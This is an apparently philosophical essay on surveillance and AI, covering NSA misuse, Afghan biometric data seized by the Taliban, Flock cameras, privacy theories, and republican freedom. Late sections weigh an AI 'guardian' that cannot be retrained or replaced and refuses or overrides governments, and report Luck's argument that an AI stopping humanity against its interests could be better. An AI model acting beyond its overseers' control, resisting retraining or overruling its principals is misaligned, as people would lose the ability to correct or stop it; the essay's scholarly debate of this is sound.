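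An employee searched for his own home number and his foreign girlfriend's. A safeguard blocked the first search because it concerned an American, but the system gave him data about her calls.

### Biometric devices in Afghanistan

American forces in Afghanistan used handheld devices called HIIDE to record people's fingerprints and irises. The military presented this as a way to track terrorists and insurgents. But The Intercept (2021) reported that the military had also collected biometric data from many Afghans who helped it, and that the Taliban had seized some of the devices in August 2021.

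The main American database held records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*. Each handheld device stored only part of this data, perhaps several thousand profiles. A former military commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had detained him for 12 days and scanned his irises with a HIIDE device. They said they would kill him if they confirmed he had been in the military, but they found no match and let him go.

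Biometric devices can be dangerous long after soldiers stop using them. Members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, bought six used American devices online. *CCC captures U.S. military biometrics database* (linus, 2022) reports that none of the data was encrypted and that a well-documented standard password was enough to open it. One device, last used in 2012, held the names, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of 2,632 people.

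It is unclear how many people the Taliban tracked down using stolen data. Human Rights Watch couldn't establish which databases the Taliban could open, and some of its evidence is based on reasonable guesses. One judge said that the Taliban had gone to her mother's home, whose address appeared only in the Supreme Court's payroll system. If the Taliban did use that system, it was hardly theft in the ordinary sense, because they had taken over the government that owned it.

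### How yearly risks add up

Suppose a surveillance system has a 2% chance each year of passing to a bad controller. If the chances are independent, the chance of this happening at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The 2% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Yearly chance of a bad controller | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 45% |
| 0.2% | 6% |
| 0% in half of all countries, 4% in the rest | 35% |
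| 1% for 25 years, then 7% for five years | 46% |

The last two rows keep an average risk of 2% at the start or over the whole period, but drop the assumption that every year carries the same, independent risk. In the third row, nobody knows whether their country is stable. Each quiet year is some evidence that it is, so the risks add up more slowly.

The fourth row describes a democracy that weakens near the end. The total is almost the same, but the chance of a bad controller in the first 25 years is only 22%. If the owners notice the decline while they are still in charge and dismantle the system in time, they avoid about half the risk.

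Deleting data after one year wouldn't change the 45% chance that the cameras pass to a bad controller, who could start watching people immediately. But that controller would inherit one year of records instead of as many as 30. The chance that a particular record still exists when a bad controller arrives would fall from as much as 45% to 2%. mitú's *Flock Cameras Are Everywhere Now, and People Are Fighting Back* reports that Flock deletes photographs after 30 days by default, which would reduce the chance to below 0.2%, though police departments can keep them longer.

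Deletion also has to cover every copy. In 1946 the Dutch authorities told municipalities to send in the registration cards marked "J" so they could be destroyed. But many municipalities had kept their own copies of the wartime lists of Jewish residents, which is why Croes and Tammes could study them decades later.

Sharing a system among many agencies also increases the risk that at least one will misuse it. If each of 3,900 police agencies independently had a 0.1% chance of serious misuse in a given year, the chance of at least one case that year would be about 98%.

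### Systems that people removed or limited

Jay Stanley of the ACLU goes too far when he writes that mass surveillance "always expands beyond the uses for which it is initially justified". These four cases can't show how often systems go wrong, because misuse is reported more often than uneventful use. In some cases, people removed a system or limited the damage.

After campaigns that drew on EFF's research, Austin, Evanston and Eugene cancelled their Flock contracts or refused to renew them. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that some cities were covering cameras with rubbish bags. A town can drop the service fairly easily because it pays year by year, at around $3,000 per camera, but its residents will still be photographed when they drive past other towns' cameras.

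The Taliban may not have obtained one important Afghan database, which held detailed personal information about soldiers and police, including the names of their relatives. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff lost access to it a week before the Taliban took Kabul and believed the United States had removed the servers from the country. Another former official said that the Taliban did have access.

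Some Afghans had protected themselves earlier by hiding their professions. Five judges left theirs off their applications for electronic identity cards because they feared the Taliban might one day read the records. A deputy commander in the armed forces registered as a farmer.

There is therefore a serious risk, but no certainty, that a surveillance system will outlast the intentions behind it. The case for this is strongest once a bad controller has become the government, because people who want to remove the system then need that government's permission.

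### Whether the cases come down to bad intent

A defender of the goals thesis can reply that these systems did harm only because somebody misused them. The Dutch registers did not help send anyone to a death camp until the Nazis used them for that purpose. Croes's research gives this reply some support, because officials registered Jews in the same way everywhere, but Jews' chances of survival varied partly with how hard the police hunted for them.

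This explains well who was to blame, but it does little to help someone decide whether to build a system. In 1938 nobody could have examined the intentions of the people who would control the Dutch register in 1941, but people could have seen that it would make every resident easier to find.

The reply also supports only the broad version of the goals thesis. Humans misused these systems, so a thesis about an AI's goals would not cover that misuse. The journalist Sam Biddle objects in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) that ascribing motives to AI lets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "off the hook".

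Not everyone who misused a system meant harm. A spokesperson for the Buford schools defended the searches as a way to protect families who live in the district. In one of the NSA cases, a member of the military searched a country's telephone numbers to help him learn its language. Calling these motives bad just because the searches were improper would be circular.

Abuses of Flock's camera network stem from both its design and the choices of the people using it. The design lets one officer search tens of thousands of cameras without a warrant, and *The Trouble with Flock Cameras is the Surveillance System's Architecture* (Fradella, 2026) argues that the problem goes beyond a few users. But EFF goes too far when it says its investigations proved that the abuses stem from the architecture itself. Thousands of agencies have access to the network, and EFF found searches about noise at only 26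 of them.

### What an AI with stable goals would prevent

Suppose that an AI controlled all access to a surveillance system and that its goals never changed. This is a generous assumption because it is hard to establish what an AI's goals are, but it shows how much stable goals could help.

An AI with good goals would help most against insiders. An analyst who wanted to read a girlfriend's messages would have to ask the AI, which could demand a reason and check it against the case files. The NSA's system blocked a search for an American's number but could not judge why an employee wanted a foreigner's. But the engineers who maintain the AI would also be insiders, and they might be able to reach the data without asking it.

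Whether the AI would resist a new purpose depends on its stable goals. If its goal is to do what its owner asks, it would have run the school searches in Buford. If its goal is only to find stolen cars, it would have refused those searches, but it would also refuse to look for a kidnapped child.

An AI's stable goals help against a new government only if that government can't retrain the AI. The AI might then refuse to compile lists of people to deport, or might delete its records on the day of an invasion. But it would have to tell a lawful change of government from an unlawful one, which is especially hard when a democracy decays gradually.

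Stable goals protect least against theft, because a thief can copy a database without taking the AI. The AI could encrypt its records or keep fewer of them, but both measures limit the system's capability.

The equipped guardian might block all four routes if nobody could find its nanobots, copy its data or retrain it. But then the people it protects could not replace it either.

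## Whether privacy is lost when only a machine looks

Suppose the equipped guardian blocks all four routes, so that nobody steals its recordings, no new government inherits them, and no human ever plays one back. Its nanobots have still recorded a couple arguing in their kitchen. Whether the couple have lost anything depends partly on what privacy is.

On the control account, people have privacy as long as they control who can get at their personal information. *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* (Birnhack, 2024) defends a version in which people should be able to decide whether, when, how and on what conditions to disclose their personal data. The couple decided none of this, so they lost their privacy as soon as the nanobots recorded them. On the access account, people lose privacy only when someone examines their information. Nobody has heard the recording, so the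 couple still have their privacy.

The difference began to matter in practice in 2013, when Snowden revealed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting communications data on whole populations. Analysts looked at only a small part of this data. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, points out that the collection was a vast invasion of privacy on the control account, while on the access account the agencies invaded the privacy only of people whose data an analyst examined. He suspects that the agencies and their critics were using different definitions of privacy.

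### The diary in the café

Macnish defends the access account with an example. You leave your diary on a café table and come back half an hour later to find it in front of a stranger. She explains that she saw you leave without it, kept it safe and never opened it. You had no control over the diary while you were gone, but Macnish thinks you lost no privacy.

Macnish thinks losing control can harm you even when you lose no privacy. Suppose you are a public figure and a stranger has your diary. She hasn't read it, but she pretends she has and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. You have lost no privacy, but you are in serious trouble. He thinks she harms you more than a stranger who reads the diary out of curiosity and never does anything about it, even though the second stranger does invade your privacy.

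Losing control also changes who gains from exposure. While you have the diary, you decide whether to publish it, and if you do, you are paid for the embarrassment. Once the stranger has it, she can sell it and keep the money, though you would be the one embarrassed. She may be too decent to do it, but you would be sensible to worry.

The example is a good reason to think that people can lose control of information without losing privacy, but a café customer who rescues a diary differs greatly from a spy agency that sets out to collect data. Macnish answers with the example of a spy who points a laser microphone at a couple's window. The couple are suspicious and play music against the glass, so the spy hears nothing. According to Macnish, the spy has wronged them by trying but has not violated the privacy of their conversation. That seems right, but it doesn't help to choose between the accounts,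 because the music also kept the couple in control of who could hear them.

Sorell, in *Bulk Collection, Intrusion and Domination*, reaches a similar view by imagining an earthquake that buries someone's letters under tons of rock. The writer has lost control of them, and anyone who dug them up could still read them, but almost certainly nobody will. Sorell doesn't think this has to count as a loss of privacy. He compares the letters to records in an intelligence archive, which holds so much data that nobody may ever notice them. He therefore denies that bulk collection is seriously intrusive, but he still objects to it because it has helped to catch few terrorists, can cast suspicion on people for phoning relatives in Yemen, and is hard for elected legislators to oversee.

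But Sorell's test is whether anyone has read the letters or is likely to, so by his own test bulk collection threatens privacy more now that software can search everything collected.

In *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, Menges (2020) agrees that the unopened diary involves no loss of privacy, but argues that a control account can imply this too. He borrows an example from the debate about free will. A surgeon secretly puts a chip in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Obama if he shows any sign of voting for somebody else. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, and the chip never intervenes. He could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems responsible for his vote. In Menges's terms, Jones lacks leeway control, the ability to choose between options, but has source control, because the vote came from him in the right way.

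Menges argues that privacy is source control over information. You have privacy as long as any information about you that reaches someone else does so because you freely and knowingly let it. The owner of the unopened diary still has privacy because nothing in the diary has reached anyone else. The table shows how three accounts of privacy apply to versions of the diary case.

| What happens to the diary | Leeway control | Source control | Access |
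|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger returns it unread | Privacy lost | Privacy kept | Privacy kept |
| The stranger secretly reads it | Lost before she reads it | Lost when she reads it | Lost when she reads it |
| You freely ask her to read the last entry, and she does | Lost before she reads it | Privacy kept | Lost when she reads it |

Menges and Macnish disagree about the bottom row. Macnish thinks that you lose some privacy when you confide in somebody, though the closeness you gain can be worth more. Menges finds this implausible but admits that people's intuitions differ. *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy* rejects source control and argues that another version of the control account becomes the access account once its defenders have dealt with the counterexamples.

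Menges and Macnish hardly disagree about surveillance itself. Both hold that the NSA's collection did not reduce anyone's privacy until somebody looked, but may have been wrong anyway. This suggests the definition of privacy matters less than it first seems to. Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, thinks privacy is a family of things that resemble one another, with no single essence. Königs suggests distinguishing "control privacy" from "access privacy" and asking what is bad about losing each.

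### The perfectly benign state

Königs separates three concerns about government surveillance: that the government collects people's data, that somebody accesses it, and that somebody uses it for objectionable purposes. He thinks collection gives people no reason to object apart from the other two concerns.

To show this, Königs imagines a state that protects its data so well that no employee ever looks at it illicitly and none of it ever leaks. The state uses the data only to enforce laws legitimately and justly, and its checks and balances are strong enough that this will never change. Königs feels uneasy even about this state. But he thinks his unease comes from experience of real surveillance systems, none of which meets these conditions, and that on reflection people should welcome the extra security.

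Königs takes a different view of access, which he thinks can harm you even if nothing bad follows. Suppose perfectly virtuous officials, sealed off from the rest of society, read your letters and can never tell anyone what was in them. He thinks they have harmed you just by reading. He admits that this is an appeal to intuition, and that a critic could make the same kind of appeal about loss of control.

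The landlord who hid a camera in a tenant's bedroom and never watched the recordings might seem to be a counterexample. Königs could reply that the tenant was at risk until the landlord died, since the landlord could have watched at any time. This risk explains much of the wrong, but perhaps not all of it. Even if nobody could ever have played the recordings, many tenants would still say that the landlord had no right to put the camera there. Their complaint is about someone entering their bedroom and deciding what happens there, so it would also apply to nanobots in the home.

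If the benign state is as harmless as Königs says, its good intentions are only part of the reason. It may seem to prove the goals thesis, because its cameras could be the same as a tyrant's, but the objections would return if its database started to leak, even if its intentions stayed the same. The example therefore fits the broadest version of the goals thesis, which covers everyone who might get hold of the data, but doesn't support the view that a well-meaning controller is enough.

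Whether Königs assumes what is in dispute depends on the question he is answering. If he is asking whether collection is wrong in itself, he is right to remove the risks from his example, because they would make it hard to judge collection alone. But the example can't show how dangerous surveillance is. Defenders of the capability thesis say that nobody can remove these risks from a real system, and imagining them gone does not answer that. Königs would agree, as he thinks the real risks are reason enough to worry about mass collection.

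The example also has a gap, because Königs rules out only illicit access, and a state that enforces its laws must examine some of the evidence. An officer who watches a recording of a burglary also sees the family who live in the house. If access is objectionable in itself, as Königs argues, even the benign state does its citizens some harm, although the benefits may outweigh it. The equipped guardian could avoid this harm by finding the burglar without any person watching the recording, but only if its own examination of the recording doesn't count as access.

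### Whether machine processing counts as access

The law lecturer Paul Bernal, whom Coyne (2019) quotes in *Bulk data collection and privacy*, identifies automated analysis as a stage between gathering data and human examination of the results. The distinction between collection and access leaves this stage out. The American judge Richard Posner argued in a newspaper article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". His reason, in a passage quoted by TeachPrivacy, was that "a computer is not a sentient being". He added that computer sifting keeps most private data away from human readers.

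The British government has used a similar argument to defend bulk interception, according to the campaign group Liberty (2018). Liberty replied that intercepting a message interferes with privacy whether or not a person sees it. The ACLU also thinks the distinction between human and computer scrutiny makes no sense. Schneier rejects it too in *Surveillance by Algorithm*, and mentions that GCHQ collected millions of webcam images from innocent Yahoo users.

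Philosophers who accept the distinction usually base it on understanding. Königs agrees with a later paper by Macnish that access by a human differs significantly from access by something that lacks "semantic understanding", roughly a grasp of what the information means. *What does privacy mean now* quotes an example from Eldon Soifer and David Elliott that makes this view attractive. If you were in the shower and noticed you were being watched through the window, it would probably matter a great deal to you whether the watcher was your neighbour or your neighbour's cat.

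Posner was writing about computers that searched for names, addresses and telephone numbers. A language model can read ten years of a woman's messages, summarise her marriage and estimate whether she is about to leave her husband. Language models understand a good deal if understanding means drawing sensible conclusions from what people write, but nobody has shown that they are conscious, which understanding may also require. Posner's point about sentience has therefore held up better than the claim that machines can't grasp meaning.

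People may not care whether what observes them is sentient. A cat's opinion of you doesn't matter, partly because the cat can't affect your life. A language model that rates job applicants can affect your life a great deal, even if it isn't sentient. On the other hand, part of the discomfort of being seen is embarrassment, and it makes little sense to be embarrassed in front of something that has no experiences. A patient might reasonably prefer a machine to examine an intimate photograph for this reason.

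*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) allows for both reactions. It distinguishes weak access, in which a system such as a camera merely acquires personal information, from strong access, in which another subject, such as a neighbour at the window, perceives or understands it. Weak access can still do harm, for instance if an algorithm uses someone's data to refuse them a mortgage without human involvement. It can also lead to strong access when the system passes on what it has found.

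This indirect route greatly weakens Posner's argument. Suppose an official asks a language model which of 10,000 people sound depressed in their messages, and it gives him 40 names. Nobody has read the messages, but the official now has intimate information about 40 people. On the access account, they have lost privacy whether or not the model understood anything. The other 9,960 have lost a little too, because the official has some evidence that they are not depressed. Posner's argument therefore holds only when the machine's conclusions don't reach another person. A guardian that warned a patient about her own tumour would meet this condition, but one that reported a kidnapper to the police would not.

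Müller (2009) argued in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* that privacy is breached whether or not the machine understands the data it analyses. If it does understand, the machine itself breaches privacy. If it doesn't, a person has to finish the analysis, and that person breaches privacy. Müller thought a person would be needed because searches for terrorists wrongly flag so many innocent people.

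A recent case fits the second half of this argument. OpenAI's software automatically flagged the ChatGPT messages of a user whom the authorities later identified as the person behind a shooting in British Columbia. According to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), the flag led to an internal review that included investigations by staff. OpenAI banned the account but decided not to tell the police, because it found no evidence of imminent planning. The case also shows why people may want a human to look, since a reviewer can correct a machine's mistake, and here arguably should have gone further.

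But Müller's argument proves less than he wanted. If software scans 10 million people's messages and staff read those of the 10,000 it flags, the staff have looked at only one person in a thousand. The argument gives no reason to think that the others lost any privacy, unless the software itself understood their messages. And a person no longer always has to finish the analysis. An AI agent could check a suspicion against other records and freeze someone's bank account by itself. If the agent understood nothing, neither half of Müller's argument would apply, even if the account holder could no longer pay the rent.

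Some of these questions already arise between friends. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search and summarise a user's text messages on a Mac. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the plugin needs the user's approval, but not that of the people who wrote the messages. OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request requires it and that chats stay on the user's computer by default. The security expert Paul Walsh compares the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout calls that comparison "a little too strong", because the user has to turn the plugin on, but he sees a significant risk.

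The user had already received all these messages, so it is not obvious that anyone gains access to them when ChatGPT finds one. But a woman who confided in a friend in 2019 could expect him to forget most of the details, and now he can ask ChatGPT to list everything she told him about her sister. Register and colleagues also draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, according to which privacy requires information to move in a way that suits its setting. Whether it does depends on who the information is about, what kind it is, who sends and receives it, and under what rules. On this theory, adding an AI to a private conversation can be a breach even if the AI understands nothing, because the people talking never accepted it as a recipient.

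### Harm from the belief that someone is watching

Some harms of surveillance can occur even if nobody looks at the information collected or misuses it. Macnish mentions Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower could see into every cell, but the prisoners could never tell whether the guard was watching. Bentham expected them to behave as if they were always being watched. Macnish argues that citizens who fear their government may likewise conform more and keep quiet about policies they dislike, which researchers call a chilling effect.

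The legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for a chilling effect in his 2016 paper "Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use". He tracked how often people viewed 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, between January 2012 and August 2014. Views dropped suddenly after Snowden's revelations in June 2013, by between 20% and 30% depending on the comparison, and the longer-term trend also changed.

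The timing fits a chilling effect, but page views can't show why people stayed away. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised page views shortly before the revelations. Even if fear explains the whole drop, it is hard to say how much harm the drop did, because some of the missing readers may have been idly curious and others may have been voters trying to understand a war.

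If Penney is right, the chilling effect began when newspapers reported the surveillance, although the NSA had already been collecting data for years. A government could therefore avoid such effects by keeping its surveillance secret, but it would then be harder to hold to account.

The equipped guardian would have the same choice. If it tells people about its nanobots, some will stop saying what they think, however often it promises not to mind. If it hides the nanobots, people will talk freely because it has deceived them.

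The philosopher Titus Stahl argues that surveillance can also damage public debate, beyond its effects on individuals. He imagines activists discussing how to present their case to the public. They may have no secrets, but they still need to decide who takes part, because people reason differently with friends than in front of officials. Feminist groups have held meetings without men for a similar reason. When a government listens to everyone, no group can decide who is present.

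Stahl connects this with Jürgen Habermas's theory that democratic decisions get their legitimacy from public discussion, which citizens must be able to conduct on their own terms. If the state is present in every discussion, citizens can't set those terms. Citizens suffer this loss as a group, so individuals' rights over their own data would not make up for it. Even a perfectly benign state would cause this loss, so Stahl's argument challenges Königs's view that data collection by such a state is unobjectionable.

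It is less clear that unread recordings have this effect. Stahl doubts that mass surveillance ruins intimate relationships, since couples keep up long-distance relationships over channels they know governments monitor. Activists also organise over monitored channels, so a critic could argue that surveillance doesn't ruin their groups either. Stahl could answer that a group has lost its say over who is present even if its discussions go well. That answer is more convincing if the listener can follow the discussion, as a language model can, than if the recording is only stored.

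## Whether a benevolent watcher takes away freedom

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a more general theory of the kind of loss Stahl describes. He argues that people are unfree whenever someone has power over them that they do not control, however kindly that person behaves. If he is right, the equipped guardian can take away people's freedom without harming them.

### The slave of a kindly master

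Pettit's theory belongs to republicanism, a tradition with roots in ancient Rome and no connection to the American party. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. If freedom is the absence of interference, the slave is free. Republicans think this is plainly wrong, because the slave does as he likes only with his master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time.

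Pettit also uses Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* as an example, according to a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Torvald, a banker, has the legal power to forbid his wife Nora many things, but he dotes on her and forbids almost nothing. Nora still has to keep him happy, and she needs his permission for anything a banker's wife would not normally do.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit gives three conditions for domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that:

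1. it is able to interfere with the other;
2. it can do so on an arbitrary basis;
3. the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

The ability to interfere arbitrarily is enough for domination, so a master who never interferes still dominates his slave. Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the interferer's decision and nothing forces the interferer to respect the interests of the people affected, as they see them. An arbitrary act can therefore be wise and well meant. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, explains that Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled" because "arbitrary" suggested that the interferer was breaking rules or acting immorally, and he meant neither.

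Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. That evening you ask for the key and she refuses. She interferes with you but doesn't dominate you, because she is following your instructions and you could have given different ones. She would dominate you if she kept the key out of concern for your health, regardless of what you had told her.

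Pettit therefore objects only to power that people don't control. He can accept a government that locks up burglars, as long as citizens can vote, protest and, as a last resort, overthrow it. He proposes the "eyeball test" as a rough check, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

Pettit's theory adds a factor missing from both the goals thesis and the capability thesis, which is whether the people under the controller can make it stop. Two guardians could have the same goals and the same nanobots, but on his theory only a guardian that people can't stop would take away their freedom.

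### Surveillance as a power over people

Helen Nissenbaum applied this theory to data collection in a 2016 lecture at Brown University, "Must Privacy Give Way to Use Regulation?" (Brown Daily Herald, 2016, *NYU professor questions big data collection*). She opposed the view that the law should let organisations collect data freely and regulate only how they use it, which she calls "big data exceptionalism" in *Deregulating Collection* (Nissenbaum, 2017). According to *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016), she argued that collecting data gives organisations the power to curtail people's freedom, and that this power is a harm even if they never use it.

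The argument works only if having data about people gives the holder power over them, and how much power it gives depends on the data. Anyone who knows about Kyle's affair can threaten him, and police who know where a protest organiser sleeps can arrest her before the march. A shop that knows only its customers' shoe sizes has hardly any power over them. Wholesale collection gives the collector power over nearly everyone, because it will include something damaging about each of them.

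Roberts (2019), in *Privacy in the Republic*, agrees that uncontrolled power reduces freedom even without interference. He argues that citizens can be sure of their privacy only if they take part in making the rules that govern it. When the police search a house under those rules, they carry out the citizens' collective will and impose nothing on them. This holds only if every citizen has the chance to take part and can influence the result. Roberts would therefore accept some surveillance, but not the equipped guardian's, since nobody voted on its rules.

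Hoye and Monaghan (2015), in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic*, doubt that the usual republican institutions can cope with surveillance. They call indiscriminate mass surveillance by the state "ipso facto dominating", because citizens have to ingratiate themselves with the state by following rules that the law barely spells out. Republican theorists normally have institutions watch one another, but Hoye and Monaghan argue that this makes things worse when surveillance is cheap, because every institution that joins in becomes another watcher. They propose stronger privacy and a dedicated "antipower" against surveillance.

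They also think that surveillance works as though no agent were behind it, since so many agencies and companies control overlapping parts of it. This is a difficulty for Pettit, who requires a master to be an agent so that the weather doesn't count as one. The IEET commentary questions this objection, because Pettit allows that organisations can be agents. Either way, the difficulty doesn't arise for the equipped guardian, because a single controller runs all the nanobots.

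A benevolent AI watcher also raises the question of whether an AI can be a master at all. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will of their own and so cannot dominate anyone. On this view, algorithms could even reduce domination, since a borrower whose application goes to an algorithm no longer depends on a bank official's mood. But Sparks and Jayaram add that customers must be able to challenge the algorithm's decisions, or it may transmit its makers' will.

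This seems right for a number-plate reader, whose possible master is the police department that runs it. It is much less plausible for a guardian that decides for itself what to look for and whom to stop. Hamilton also points out that people adapt to algorithms that haven't interfered with them. His example is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted adverts don't spoil the surprise.

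Other republicans argue that state surveillance can protect freedom as well as threaten it, because private people also dominate one another. A gangmaster who holds migrant workers' passports is as much a master as Torvald, and the state can't free the workers if it can't find out about him. On this argument, people who use technology to block all state surveillance may be acting wrongly. But the same republicans regard the state's partnership with technology companies as a serious potential source of domination. They would make the companies legally liable, to give them a reason to side with civil society groups in protecting users' privacy.

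The equipped guardian would free the gangmaster's workers and everyone in a similar position, much as the Sysop was supposed to. But the guardian would itself become a single master in place of thousands of small ones, and unlike them, it could not be punished by any court.

### Sparrow's case against friendly AI

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, intelligent computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks that researchers who try to make AI friendly are only trying to improve the luck. The pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs Sparrow's argument in numbered premises, which in a slightly condensed form are:

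1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

One objection to the fourth premise is that a friendly AI would interfere only when it was good for us. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. A better objection is that the AI could ask people what they want and then carry it out, like a very efficient civil service. Sparrow thinks this objection has some merit, but that a government leaves its citizens free only if they can check it when its reasons don't convince them. The people who worry about superintelligence generally want it to be friendly because they assume it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so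 they can hardly also claim that people could overthrow it.

Sparrow then considers an AI that is guaranteed never to turn on us because it will never want to. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but still concludes that the AI would dominate people, since it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI were *unable* to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would be an agent. He also points out that locking in its motives would make mistakes about people's interests harder to correct.

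A great deal depends here on the difference between an AI that will never want to harm people and one that cannot want to. If the guarantee that it will never want to rests on the AI's good character, and that character could change, the guarantee is weak. If it rests on a design that rules out any change, then the AI cannot want to harm people, and by Sparrow's own standard it might leave them free. Pettit's theory also has room for such a case, though mere goodwill is not enough. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, notes that Pettit accepts a limit inside the agent's own mind if it disables the agent in the way a phobia does.

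Sparrow suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook all this partly because technology fortunes fund much of their work. Even if that is true, it has no bearing on whether they are right. More importantly, he concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Giving up freedom could then be justified, and Luck responds to him on this point.

### The comparison with God

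Luck replaces the AI in the argument with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, which Swinburne argues makes God perfectly good too. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices. People could not control or overthrow God, even if God consulted them first, and they could not look God in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow's argument works, it also shows that nobody who values freedom should want a perfectly good God to exist. Many people do want this, including some who don't believe in God, and Luck argues that they must reject one of the argument's premises.

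A republican can accept the conclusion, as some atheists would. Sparrow's argument assumes that the AI is friendly, so it can't be defended by replying that God is good by definition, whereas somebody would have to make the AI good and might fail. That possibility of failure is still an excellent reason for caution about real AI.

Luck would give up the first premise, at least in its unqualified form. He describes two futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technologies that leave them decadent and fearful, and they decide to protect their luxury by attacking every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second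 future is clearly better, even though the AI in it dominates humanity.

Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons. The right sort of dominator would treat the loss of freedom as a reason against intervening each time. It would leave alone a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but would stop one who burns a child with a cigarette. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would sacrifice children's interests in good care and intimacy.

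The alien example is less damaging to republicans than it looks, because the aliens can lose their freedom too. Someone who cares only about reducing domination could therefore prefer the future in which the AI saves the aliens. The example does show that humanity should not be able to do whatever it likes, but a court in which the aliens had a say might restrain humanity as well as an uncontrolled AI would. Parents are also a poor model for the equipped guardian, because children grow up, and courts and relatives can step in when parents behave badly. Luck accepts that there are important differences, and he isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

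An uncomfortable consequence of his proposal is that the guardian could interfere very rarely and still watch every family all the time. To ignore harsh words but stop cigarette burns, it has to observe both and tell them apart.

### How likely the interference is

Sparrow and Luck agree that a friendly superintelligence takes away freedom. It might take away very little on the "pure negative" account of the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, which Moen sets out. They hold that one person makes another unfree to do something only by preventing them from doing it. Power over people matters because it affects how likely prevention is. Kramer imagines a giant who could subdue everyone around him but almost certainly never will. On this account, the giant reduces their freedom only slightly, however strong he is.

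Carter and Kramer measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations of things she can do. Suppose a woman can go to a protest or stay at home, and can praise the government or keep quiet. That makes four combinations. If the government stops anyone from protesting who hasn't praised it, she has three left. If there is only a 50% chance that it would stop her, she has 3.5 on average. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a giant will take away all four, she has 3.996. (This treats the combinations as equally important, which a serious measure would not.)

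Pettit replied to this way of thinking in "Freedom and Probability" (2008), an answer to an article by Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson. He argued that if freedom depends on how likely interference is, a slave can make himself freer by flattering his master. Pettit finds this absurd, because having to flatter someone is a mark of being unfree. He thinks the likelihood that someone will acquire the power to interfere matters to freedom, but the likelihood that they will use a power they already have does not. The equipped guardian already has its nanobots, so on Pettit's view a low chance of misuse does not make people free.

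Kramer gives a good answer about flattery, using an example in which "Barry the large Bully" won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has spent some time currying favour. The flattery doesn't give Ernest a new freedom, because he was already free to flatter now and eat later. But he can't eat the apple without flattering anyone, and on the pure negative account that missing combination is a loss of freedom, as it is for the woman who has to praise the government.

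Pettit has to say that the giant whom nobody needs to flatter makes everyone unfree merely by being so strong, while Carter and Kramer have to say that a slave would lose almost no freedom if his master were certain never to interfere. Both conclusions are hard to accept. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that neither side can fully explain the freedom people lose under a master.

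The probability account fits the goals thesis, because an AI's goals largely determine how likely it is to interfere. But people under the guardian can take little comfort from this account unless they can estimate that probability, which is doubtful because an AI's goals are hard to test. Kramer avoids this problem in his example by stipulating what the giant will do.

### Neighbours who could gang up

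Simpson objects that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. Suppose a slave has three masters, none of whom can overpower him alone, though any two could together. If one wants to attack and the other two refuse, the slave depends on their continuing to refuse, so they dominate him. Now suppose the hostile master becomes kind too. Two masters would have to change their minds to put the slave in danger, instead of one, but he still depends on their goodwill. Pettit says goodwill is not enough for freedom, so the slave is still unfree.

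Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position. In a village of 100 people where any three could overpower a fourth, 156,849 different trios could overpower any given villager. A government can protect people from their neighbours, but then they need protection from the government. On Pettit's theory, that protection comes from the people's readiness to resist the government together. But Simpson argues that any group strong enough to check a government could also crush an individual.

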